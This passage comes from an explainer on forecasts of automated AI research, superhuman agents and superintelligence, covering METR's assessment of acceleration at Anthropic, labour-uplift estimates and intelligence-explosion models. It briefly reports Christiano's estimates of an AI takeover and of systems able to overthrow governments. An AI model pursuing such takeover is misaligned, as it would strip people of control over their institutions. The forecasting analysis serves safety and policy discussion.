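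To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, the reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose a forecaster gives the automated AI researcher a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and the reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule that out. The unconditional probability is then 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, which makes arrival in 2027 less likely than not. The 20% estimate isn't far-fetched, given that more than a thousand AI company employees and several chief executives called for a slower pace in 2026.

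The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 has a different condition, that the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely. Multiplying by 80% to remove the condition lowers the chance by 2039 from 25% to roughly 20%, by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and by 2065 from 75% to 60%, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

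Paul Christiano's forecasts of superintelligence and AI takeover cover the same year but carry different conditions. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and used to run the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI companies do not slow down. By superintelligence he means systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Patel describes them as able to overthrow the government. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the same year at closer to 10% than 1%.

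The one in three is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% includes the possibility that somebody does. Dividing the 10% by the one in three, which gives about 30%, therefore doesn't yield the chance that such a system would take over. Christiano would put the risk of takeover within the year at "significantly more than" 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them significantly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can. That figure has no deadline, so it isn't a forecast for 2027 or 2030.

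### How the *AI 2027* authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their medians for long enough that readers can see how much such forecasts change. The medians below are for the arrival of a superhuman general agent. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the AI Futures Project said only that both medians were about a year and a half earlier than before.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
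|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the team) | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the team) |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland corrected errors in the original model and accounted for evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down ("downlift"). Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose reasons appear in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and it hadn't. It now seemed to him that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would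 need a breakthrough that broke the existing trend.

Coding caused the first reversal, in April 2026. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given rate of success. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four, while Lifland settled on four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median forecast for the automated coder's arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

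In August the team added other methods, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. Its preferred method starts with labour uplift and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 now and would be 20 for an automated coder, and that the excess doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would then take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. That was close to his April date, and the team's forecasts changed little.

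The forecasts changed a great deal in November, when METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic implied that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. He had forecast a 50% chance of an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028, but now every author thought 2027 likely.

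This last revision is somewhat doubtful, because the model that produced the February 2027 date had just assigned such a low probability to the evidence. The authors describe their search for what went wrong with the model as highly preliminary. But several of their cruder extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, still give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

The team also compares events with its scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The AI newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The objection was a good one at the time, but by November,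 if METR was right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

Other forecasters moved in the same directions at the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, from April 2026, found that Benjamin Todd was the only person it tracked who moved to an earlier date during 2025, and that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These swings are weak evidence that any one forecaster has special insight, because most were watching the same few models and reading one another's work.

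### Who has forecast AI progress best

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scores several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. According to Todd, a forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever these executives promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

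Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he still underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

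The institute's own survey had a similar problem. Respondents forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median answers fell between three and four hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a result already within that range, 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

These results are a good reason to shift the panel's dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. Nobody can yet score a forecast of an automated AI researcher, let alone a takeover. The most aggressive forecasters also look good in a period of fast progress, and many of them would have scored badly had Todd checked how soon they expected AI to change employment or economic growth. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on either so far. Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that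 someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late, because they doubt that the scores measure what matters. Such a forecaster could be wrong about every FrontierMath result and still have no reason to abandon a forecast of AGI in 2050.

### Current forecasts, milestone by milestone

Patel (2026) explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he abandoned his view from earlier that year that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gives a median of 2039 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, with estimates ranging from 2028 to 2050.

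| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Automated AI researcher | Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 | No slowdown, for the 2028 date |
| AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Patel | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months | None stated |
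| Superhuman general agent | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | None stated |
| AI beyond any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Erdil, to Patel | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| AI beyond any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo, to Patel | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown |
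| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Forecasting Research Institute | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | Panel agrees it exists before 2100 |
| Full automation | Erdil, to Patel | Median of 2040 | None stated |
| AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Sentinel | Median of 2039 | No slowdown or catastrophe |
| AI able to overthrow a government | Christiano, to Patel | One in three within a year | No slowdown |
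| AI takeover | Christiano, to Patel | About 10% within a year | Allows for a slowdown; higher at full speed |

These forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 if their milestones are ignored, but the people who date the automated AI researcher hardly disagree. Lifland and colleagues give it somewhat more than a 50% chance in 2027 and Mowshowitz somewhat less, which is a small difference given how vague the evidence is. An automated AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so their forecasts imply that the coding milestone arrives at least as early. Christiano's one-in-three chance is also consistent with these forecasts, because it is for a more powerful system than the superhuman general agent, which the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance over a similar period.

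These forecasts are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on large parts of his essay. Mowshowitz gave his forecast while reviewing the AI Futures Project's, and all of these forecasters, including Christiano, were responding to METR's report. Erdil and the institute's panel give no date for the automated AI researcher, so the table can't show whether the sceptics would accept one.

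Matching definitions narrows the gap between forecasts much less for the superhuman general agent. The institute's milestone is broader than AI research, but it is not obviously harder to reach than a superhuman general agent, since a 90th-percentile professional is an easier target than a top expert. The institute's version is harder in other ways, because falling short in a single occupation is enough to fail it, and the system must be on sale at a limited price and recognised by most of the panel. Those details could account for a few years of the gap. The survey also took place before the evidence of the summer and autumn, and the panel didn't have to assume that governments would leave AI alone. Even so, the experts' answers imply at most a 20% chance by 2039, and it is hard to see how definitions could reconcile that with Patel's expectation of such a system by 2030.

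Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree after every check, because they were in the same room discussing the same event. Patel reports that they don't consider the difference huge, and it probably isn't for deciding whether the world needs a plan. In a calculation of extinction risk, however, replacing Erdil's 10–20% with Kokotajlo's more than 50% multiplies the answer by at least two and a half. They differ over whether AI that automates research could set off a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps producing better software on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Tadepalli adds that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and have no bearing on whether general ability would quickly follow. A sceptic could therefore accept 2027 for the automated AI researcher and keep a date in the 2040s for the superhuman general agent.

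## Estimate the time from automated coding to automated AI research

An automated coder still needs people to decide what it should build and to interpret the results. The time from automated coding to automated AI research is how long AI takes to learn to do both. That depends on how much of this work AI still can't do when the automated coder arrives, and on how fast AI is improving by then.

### What research needs besides code

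Writing code is only one part of AI research. Suppose an AI company wants its model to be more helpful in long conversations. Its researchers have to decide what "more helpful" means and how to measure it. If they have fifty promising changes to the training method but only enough computing power to test five, they have to choose which five. After they write the code and run the tests, they have to judge whether a small improvement is real, whether it will survive in a much larger model, and whether the model has merely learned to score well on the measure.

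Picking the five experiments and interpreting their results takes research taste, and deciding what to aim for takes judgement about vague goals. That judgement is harder to train into an AI than coding, because a computer can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was right.

Computing power also limits research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them with AI's help. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

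### Why fast coding is not enough

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose a research project needs 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work. If AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's figure for an automated coder, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the whole project takes 52.5, so it is about 1.9 times as fast as before. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so faster coding alone can at most double its speed. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

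The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but in practice the mix changes. When code takes little effort to produce, a researcher can test six versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best. The extra code replaces some of the thinking, so the speed-up can exceed 2. The law also leaves out time spent waiting for chips, which would lower the speed-up. Even with a superb automated coder, a company's research could become only a few times faster.

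### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI usage for the work. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

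METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, which lets analysts compare models that took different tests, just as examiners compare students who sat different papers. A model scores high by passing tasks that other models fail. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

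Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

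The shape of the trend is also debatable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that unreleased internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single step and nothing else had changed, though someone looking only at public models could argue for it.

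METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team, though not all, settled on a rough doubling for well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

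Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind that finding.

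The estimate that progress has roughly doubled is fairly trustworthy, since part of the evidence is public and, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up is less reliable, because METR called it substantially uncertain and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

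### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a company reaches it when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

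In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

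Cotra may well be right, but METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR compared it with a period that it said might have been unusually slow. Either way, the threshold is a poor proxy for the automated AI researcher, because a company can cross it while people still choose all the important experiments. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

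### From the pace of progress to labour uplift

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra starts with a pace of progress and works out the labour uplift needed to produce it.

Cotra begins with the two sources of AI capability, training compute and better algorithms, whose effects multiply. Suppose each makes training four times as effective in a normal year, for a total factor of 16. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 256. Training compute still contributes only its usual factor of 4, so algorithms have to contribute 64, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms had accounted for two-thirds of past progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast as normal. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share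 of it are uncertain.

Algorithmic progress depends on research labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment computing power. If that computing power stays on its old trend, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

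Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Research uses up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the company hires at much the same rate as before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months of fast progress would be perhaps 10, and stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

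An uplift of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, including the thinking, reading and meetings. This is better than having ten times as many researchers, because people on large teams get in each other's way. Cotra notes that the figure is consistent with informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October.

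The result is sensitive to its inputs. The table applies Cotra's method, before accounting for diminishing returns, and assumes that algorithms supplied half of past progress. It uses both METR's headline estimate of the pace and the lower estimate that includes other developers' models.

| Pace of progress compared with before | Computing power for experiments | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
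| 2 times | On its old trend | 9 |
| 2 times | Twice its old trend | 4.5 |
| 1.4 times | On its old trend | 3.2 |
| 1.4 times | Twice its old trend | 1.6 |

### The dispute over labour uplift

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind. One reason is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute that Anthropic gives its researchers for experiments. Tadepalli argues that this faster growth is extremely likely, since a company whose researchers had become much more productive would be foolish not to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

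This is a strong objection to Cotra's 10, but it doesn't fully support Tadepalli's conclusion that experiment computing matters about as much as AI. A factor of 1.24 leaves most of a 1.9-fold acceleration unexplained, so experiment computing would have to have grown to well over twice its trend. METR, which saw evidence about the competing explanations that it couldn't publish, still attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

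Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift hard to believe. On his assumptions, if AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, rather than give up frontier models. The 98% figure assumes that having 50 times as many researchers is worth only about as much as making each one 7 times as fast. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

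OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that either trade implies an uplift of about 1.3, which in Greenblatt's model speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%. He expects the true uplift to be higher, but not by much.

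The survey is useful because it asks about a trade, and people may think harder about losing colleagues than about choosing an emoji in a poll. But it compares newer models with GPT-5.2, which already helped a great deal, so 1.3 is only the extra uplift from the newer models. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total uplift would be about 2. The answers also describe OpenAI, whereas METR studied Anthropic.

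Tadepalli's argument about the Slack polls is more convincing. People tend to remember the jobs that AI did very well. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI, but he wouldn't claim that all his work goes five times as fast. He also doubts that people who reported being 12 times as productive would have said "1,100% more productive".

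METR's own studies support him. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), people reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. A trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, although they believed they had become 20% faster. That result is now old, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) does not provide a reliable new estimate. Many programmers refused to join the next trial because they did not want to work without AI, so it probably underestimated the benefit.

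Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates the gain in research output from the amount of code produced, not from self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa assumes that coding takes half of a researcher's time, that AI helps only with coding, and that output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

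The estimated uplift is nearly 3 whether code is a somewhat better or somewhat worse substitute for other work. If it's a poor substitute, people will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding much faster (about 23 times, in one of his cases) to produce so much code. If it's a good substitute, they'll have spent more time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour explains the total. But under a strict version of Amdahl's law, people who divided their time sensibly could never have more than doubled their code, so either the strict version is wrong for AI research or a lot of the new code isn't worth much.

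Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In the early-2025 trial, programmers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a given job, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only ten programmers. Dividing eight by 1.8 and taking the square root reduces the uplift to about 2.1. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would reduce the uplift to about 1.6. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

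His figure is for the spring, and it leaves out any help with tasks other than coding. At about that time, Greenblatt, a well-informed observer, wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he thought an uplift of 4 very unlikely and would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. He had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's finding should raise his estimate.

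Tadepalli's remaining evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic on public models, after many people, himself included, had dismissed it. If better internal models gave the leaders a decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. He admits that DeepMind may still trail on internal models. DeepMind's recovery is evidence against a runaway lead, but it is only weak evidence about the size of the uplift, since a company can catch up by spending more on chips or copying ideas that its rivals have shown to work.

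An uplift at Anthropic of between 2.5 and 6 in October fits this evidence better than 1.3 or 12. Kwa estimated 2.5 before the latest models came out, and 6 allows for most of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, along with some growth in computing for experiments. Even an uplift of 6 would mean only that people get much more research done while still making the important choices themselves.

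### Extrapolating to the automated AI researcher

The AI Futures Project turns this evidence into dates in several ways, and the two most useful follow research taste and labour uplift.

Lifland and colleagues estimate how AI's research taste compares with that of human researchers today and how fast it's improving, then extend a straight line to the level an automated AI researcher needs. The simplest version assumes AI progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration from automation, so it's cautious in one respect. It still gives a date in the second half of 2027, because the recent pace is well above the historical one.

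The estimate depends heavily on how good AI's research taste is at the start. In the middle run of the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI already has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That level is inferred from the pace of progress, since nobody measured it directly, and an AI with worse taste could produce the same pace if experiment computing had grown faster than the team assumes. The tests on which AI has matched expert taste have checkable answers, and METR's benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, so both provide little evidence of how well AI handles vague goals.

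The labour uplift method fits an exponential curve to researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, then extends the curve until it reaches the uplift expected from an automated AI researcher. This gives a later date, mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think the date could be earlier, because uplift may grow faster than exponentially, or later, because the reported uplift may be too high.

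The reports are also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's August estimate that the uplift for programmers was only about 2. If it had reached 12 by October, then at the growth rate he assumed it would reach the automated coder's level of 20 about four months later, and Anthropic would have an automated coder in early 2027. This is possible, but it's more likely that the polls overstate the uplift, as self-reports have before.

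The team also extrapolates Anthropic's graph of the share of its research tasks that AI does at each level of independence. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads the same data as showing that Claude will take the lead on internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This method tracks the milestone directly, but the last few percent of tasks may include choosing what to research, which is worth more than all the debugging.

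### How long the gap is likely to be

These methods estimate when the automated AI researcher will arrive, so finding the gap requires comparing their results with forecasts for the automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo expected the coder in about spring 2028 and gave the researcher a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year, which suggests a gap of around eight months. Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate, but both forecasts rest on the same person's assumptions.

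The filtered simulations suggest a shorter gap of about five months, with AI matching the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and an automated AI researcher arriving in February 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have roughly median taste, so five months is a fair estimate of the time from automated coding to automated AI research if AI progress keeps accelerating.

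The time between the two milestones could also be close to zero. A company that would rather lose all its engineers than its AI must already trust the AI to interpret vague requests and notice when a plan is going wrong, because engineers do those things every day. An AI that can do this may need little further improvement to automate research.

For the slow case, suppose the automated coder arrives with weak judgement that would have taken three years to fix at the pace of progress before AI helped. Fixing it would take 18 months at twice that pace, or just over two years at 1.4 times. It would take longer still if AI could learn judgement only from experiments that take months to finish, since faster coding wouldn't shorten those.

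A defensible range for the gap is therefore zero to two years, with a middle estimate of about eight months. Tadepalli's figures point to the upper half of the range, and Cotra's to the lower half. Cotra's figures also imply that much of the acceleration will happen before the automated coder arrives.

The clearest sign that the gap is closing would be if AI contributed significantly, without human direction, to the parts of model training where METR has so far found only early signs of ability. Companies could also test research taste directly by letting AI and senior researchers each choose experiments with the same computing budget, then comparing the results six months later. OpenAI could repeat its survey and ask what researchers would give up rather than lose AI entirely. If the answer rose from 40% of headcount towards 100%, the company would be getting closer to preferring AI to its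 researchers.

The pace of progress is also evidence, provided that someone outside the company can see how much computing power goes to experiments. If the pace rose from 2 times the historical rate to 3 times while that computing power stayed on trend, the rise would be hard to explain unless AI were taking over more than the coding. If engineers kept merging more code but the pace didn't change, the likelier explanation would be a shortage of chips or good ideas, and a gap of a year or more between automated coding and automated AI research would become more likely than a shorter one.

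## Estimate the time from automated AI research to a superhuman general agent

An automated AI researcher may still be mediocre at law, medicine or managing a business, all of which a superhuman general agent has to master. The time between the two milestones depends on how fast AI research goes once AI does all of it, and on whether better AI research soon makes AI better at everything else.

### The feedback loop

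Economists describe the loop with an equation for software progress:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much work it does on a given stock of chips. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps, and it's usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, ten times the effort produces about four times the progress. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A slows growth by about 24%.

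While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, each improvement brings the next one sooner, which produces the software-only singularity that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. If β exceeds λ, progress slows.

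Suppose λ−β is 0.2 and the first doubling of A takes three months. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so the first five take just under 12 months. Each later set of five takes half as long as the previous set, so the total never exceeds about 23 months. If λ−β is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good, take 17 months when λ−β is 0.2 and five years when it is −0.2.

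Unlimited doublings in 23 months are impossible. By the thirtieth, the formula allows less than two days per doubling, and no company can train a new model in that time. There must also be some limit to what software can get out of a fixed stock of chips, though nobody knows where it is. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought, discusses an estimate that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years, but James Tillman, one of the two researchers on the episode, doubts this estimate.

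The formula also assumes that better software only adds more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, which lets a company run more copies of an AI on the same chips, from capability, which lets the AI do tasks that previously only people could do. If an AI can't judge an experiment, a million copies of it will still need a person to do so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data to the equation, as well as the computing power to run AI researchers, test their ideas and train the next model. A shortage of any of these weakens the self-improvement loop.

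The gap can be short even without acceleration. Automating research gives a company far more researchers than it could ever hire. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that this would make progress much faster even if it never accelerated afterwards. If the extra researchers cut the first doubling to one month but λ−β is −0.2, ten doublings take 20 months, only slightly longer than in the accelerating case that began with a three-month doubling.

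### Returns to software research

Researchers often express the condition for acceleration as a ratio, r = λ/β. If research effort grows steadily, software quality eventually doubles r times each time effort doubles, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding good results). Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. The estimates also rely on poor measures of research effort and the resulting improvements. According to Forethought, AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions. Erdil himself worked on an earlier analysis of these returns. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*,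 summarise it as finding that acceleration is possible, but that the evidence is mixed and imperfect.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought base their estimates mainly on how much less computing power AI needs each year to reach the same performance. They then raise these estimates, the AI Futures Project explains, because better software also lets a company reach higher performance with the computing power it already has.

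METR's assessment of Anthropic led Davidson to revise his view of each link in the loop. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He also thinks a given amount of research effort produces somewhat more progress than he had believed, since some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier. He changed his mind least about whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. He calls the overall change a moderate update towards expecting an intelligence explosion, but says it "could still go either way".

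Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up still has to explain it. If progress has doubled and AI labour contributed little, either other inputs grew faster or research yields more progress than expected, and the second would make a later explosion more likely. Tadepalli answers that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more chips for experiments, which would leave λ and β unchanged.

The evidence therefore puts r around 1. If r is close to 1, whether it is above or below 1 affects this gap less than the word "explosion" suggests. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about 26 months when r is 1.1 and 35 months when r is 0.9. The two paths separate dramatically only over many more doublings, and reaching a superhuman general agent may not take that many.

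### Scarce computing power

If each new idea needs a large experiment, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips, because an AI company can't copy chips the way it can copy its AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu study this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for missing chips by thinking harder, for example by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better, and the loop accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing. Lasting acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone would have been enough to cause an explosion.

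When the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1, whether the loop accelerates depends on how much of research effort comes from computing power. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. The loop accelerates if labour can fully replace computing power. If the elasticity is 1 and the two matter equally, only half of λ counts, which is 0.3 against a β of 0.4, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

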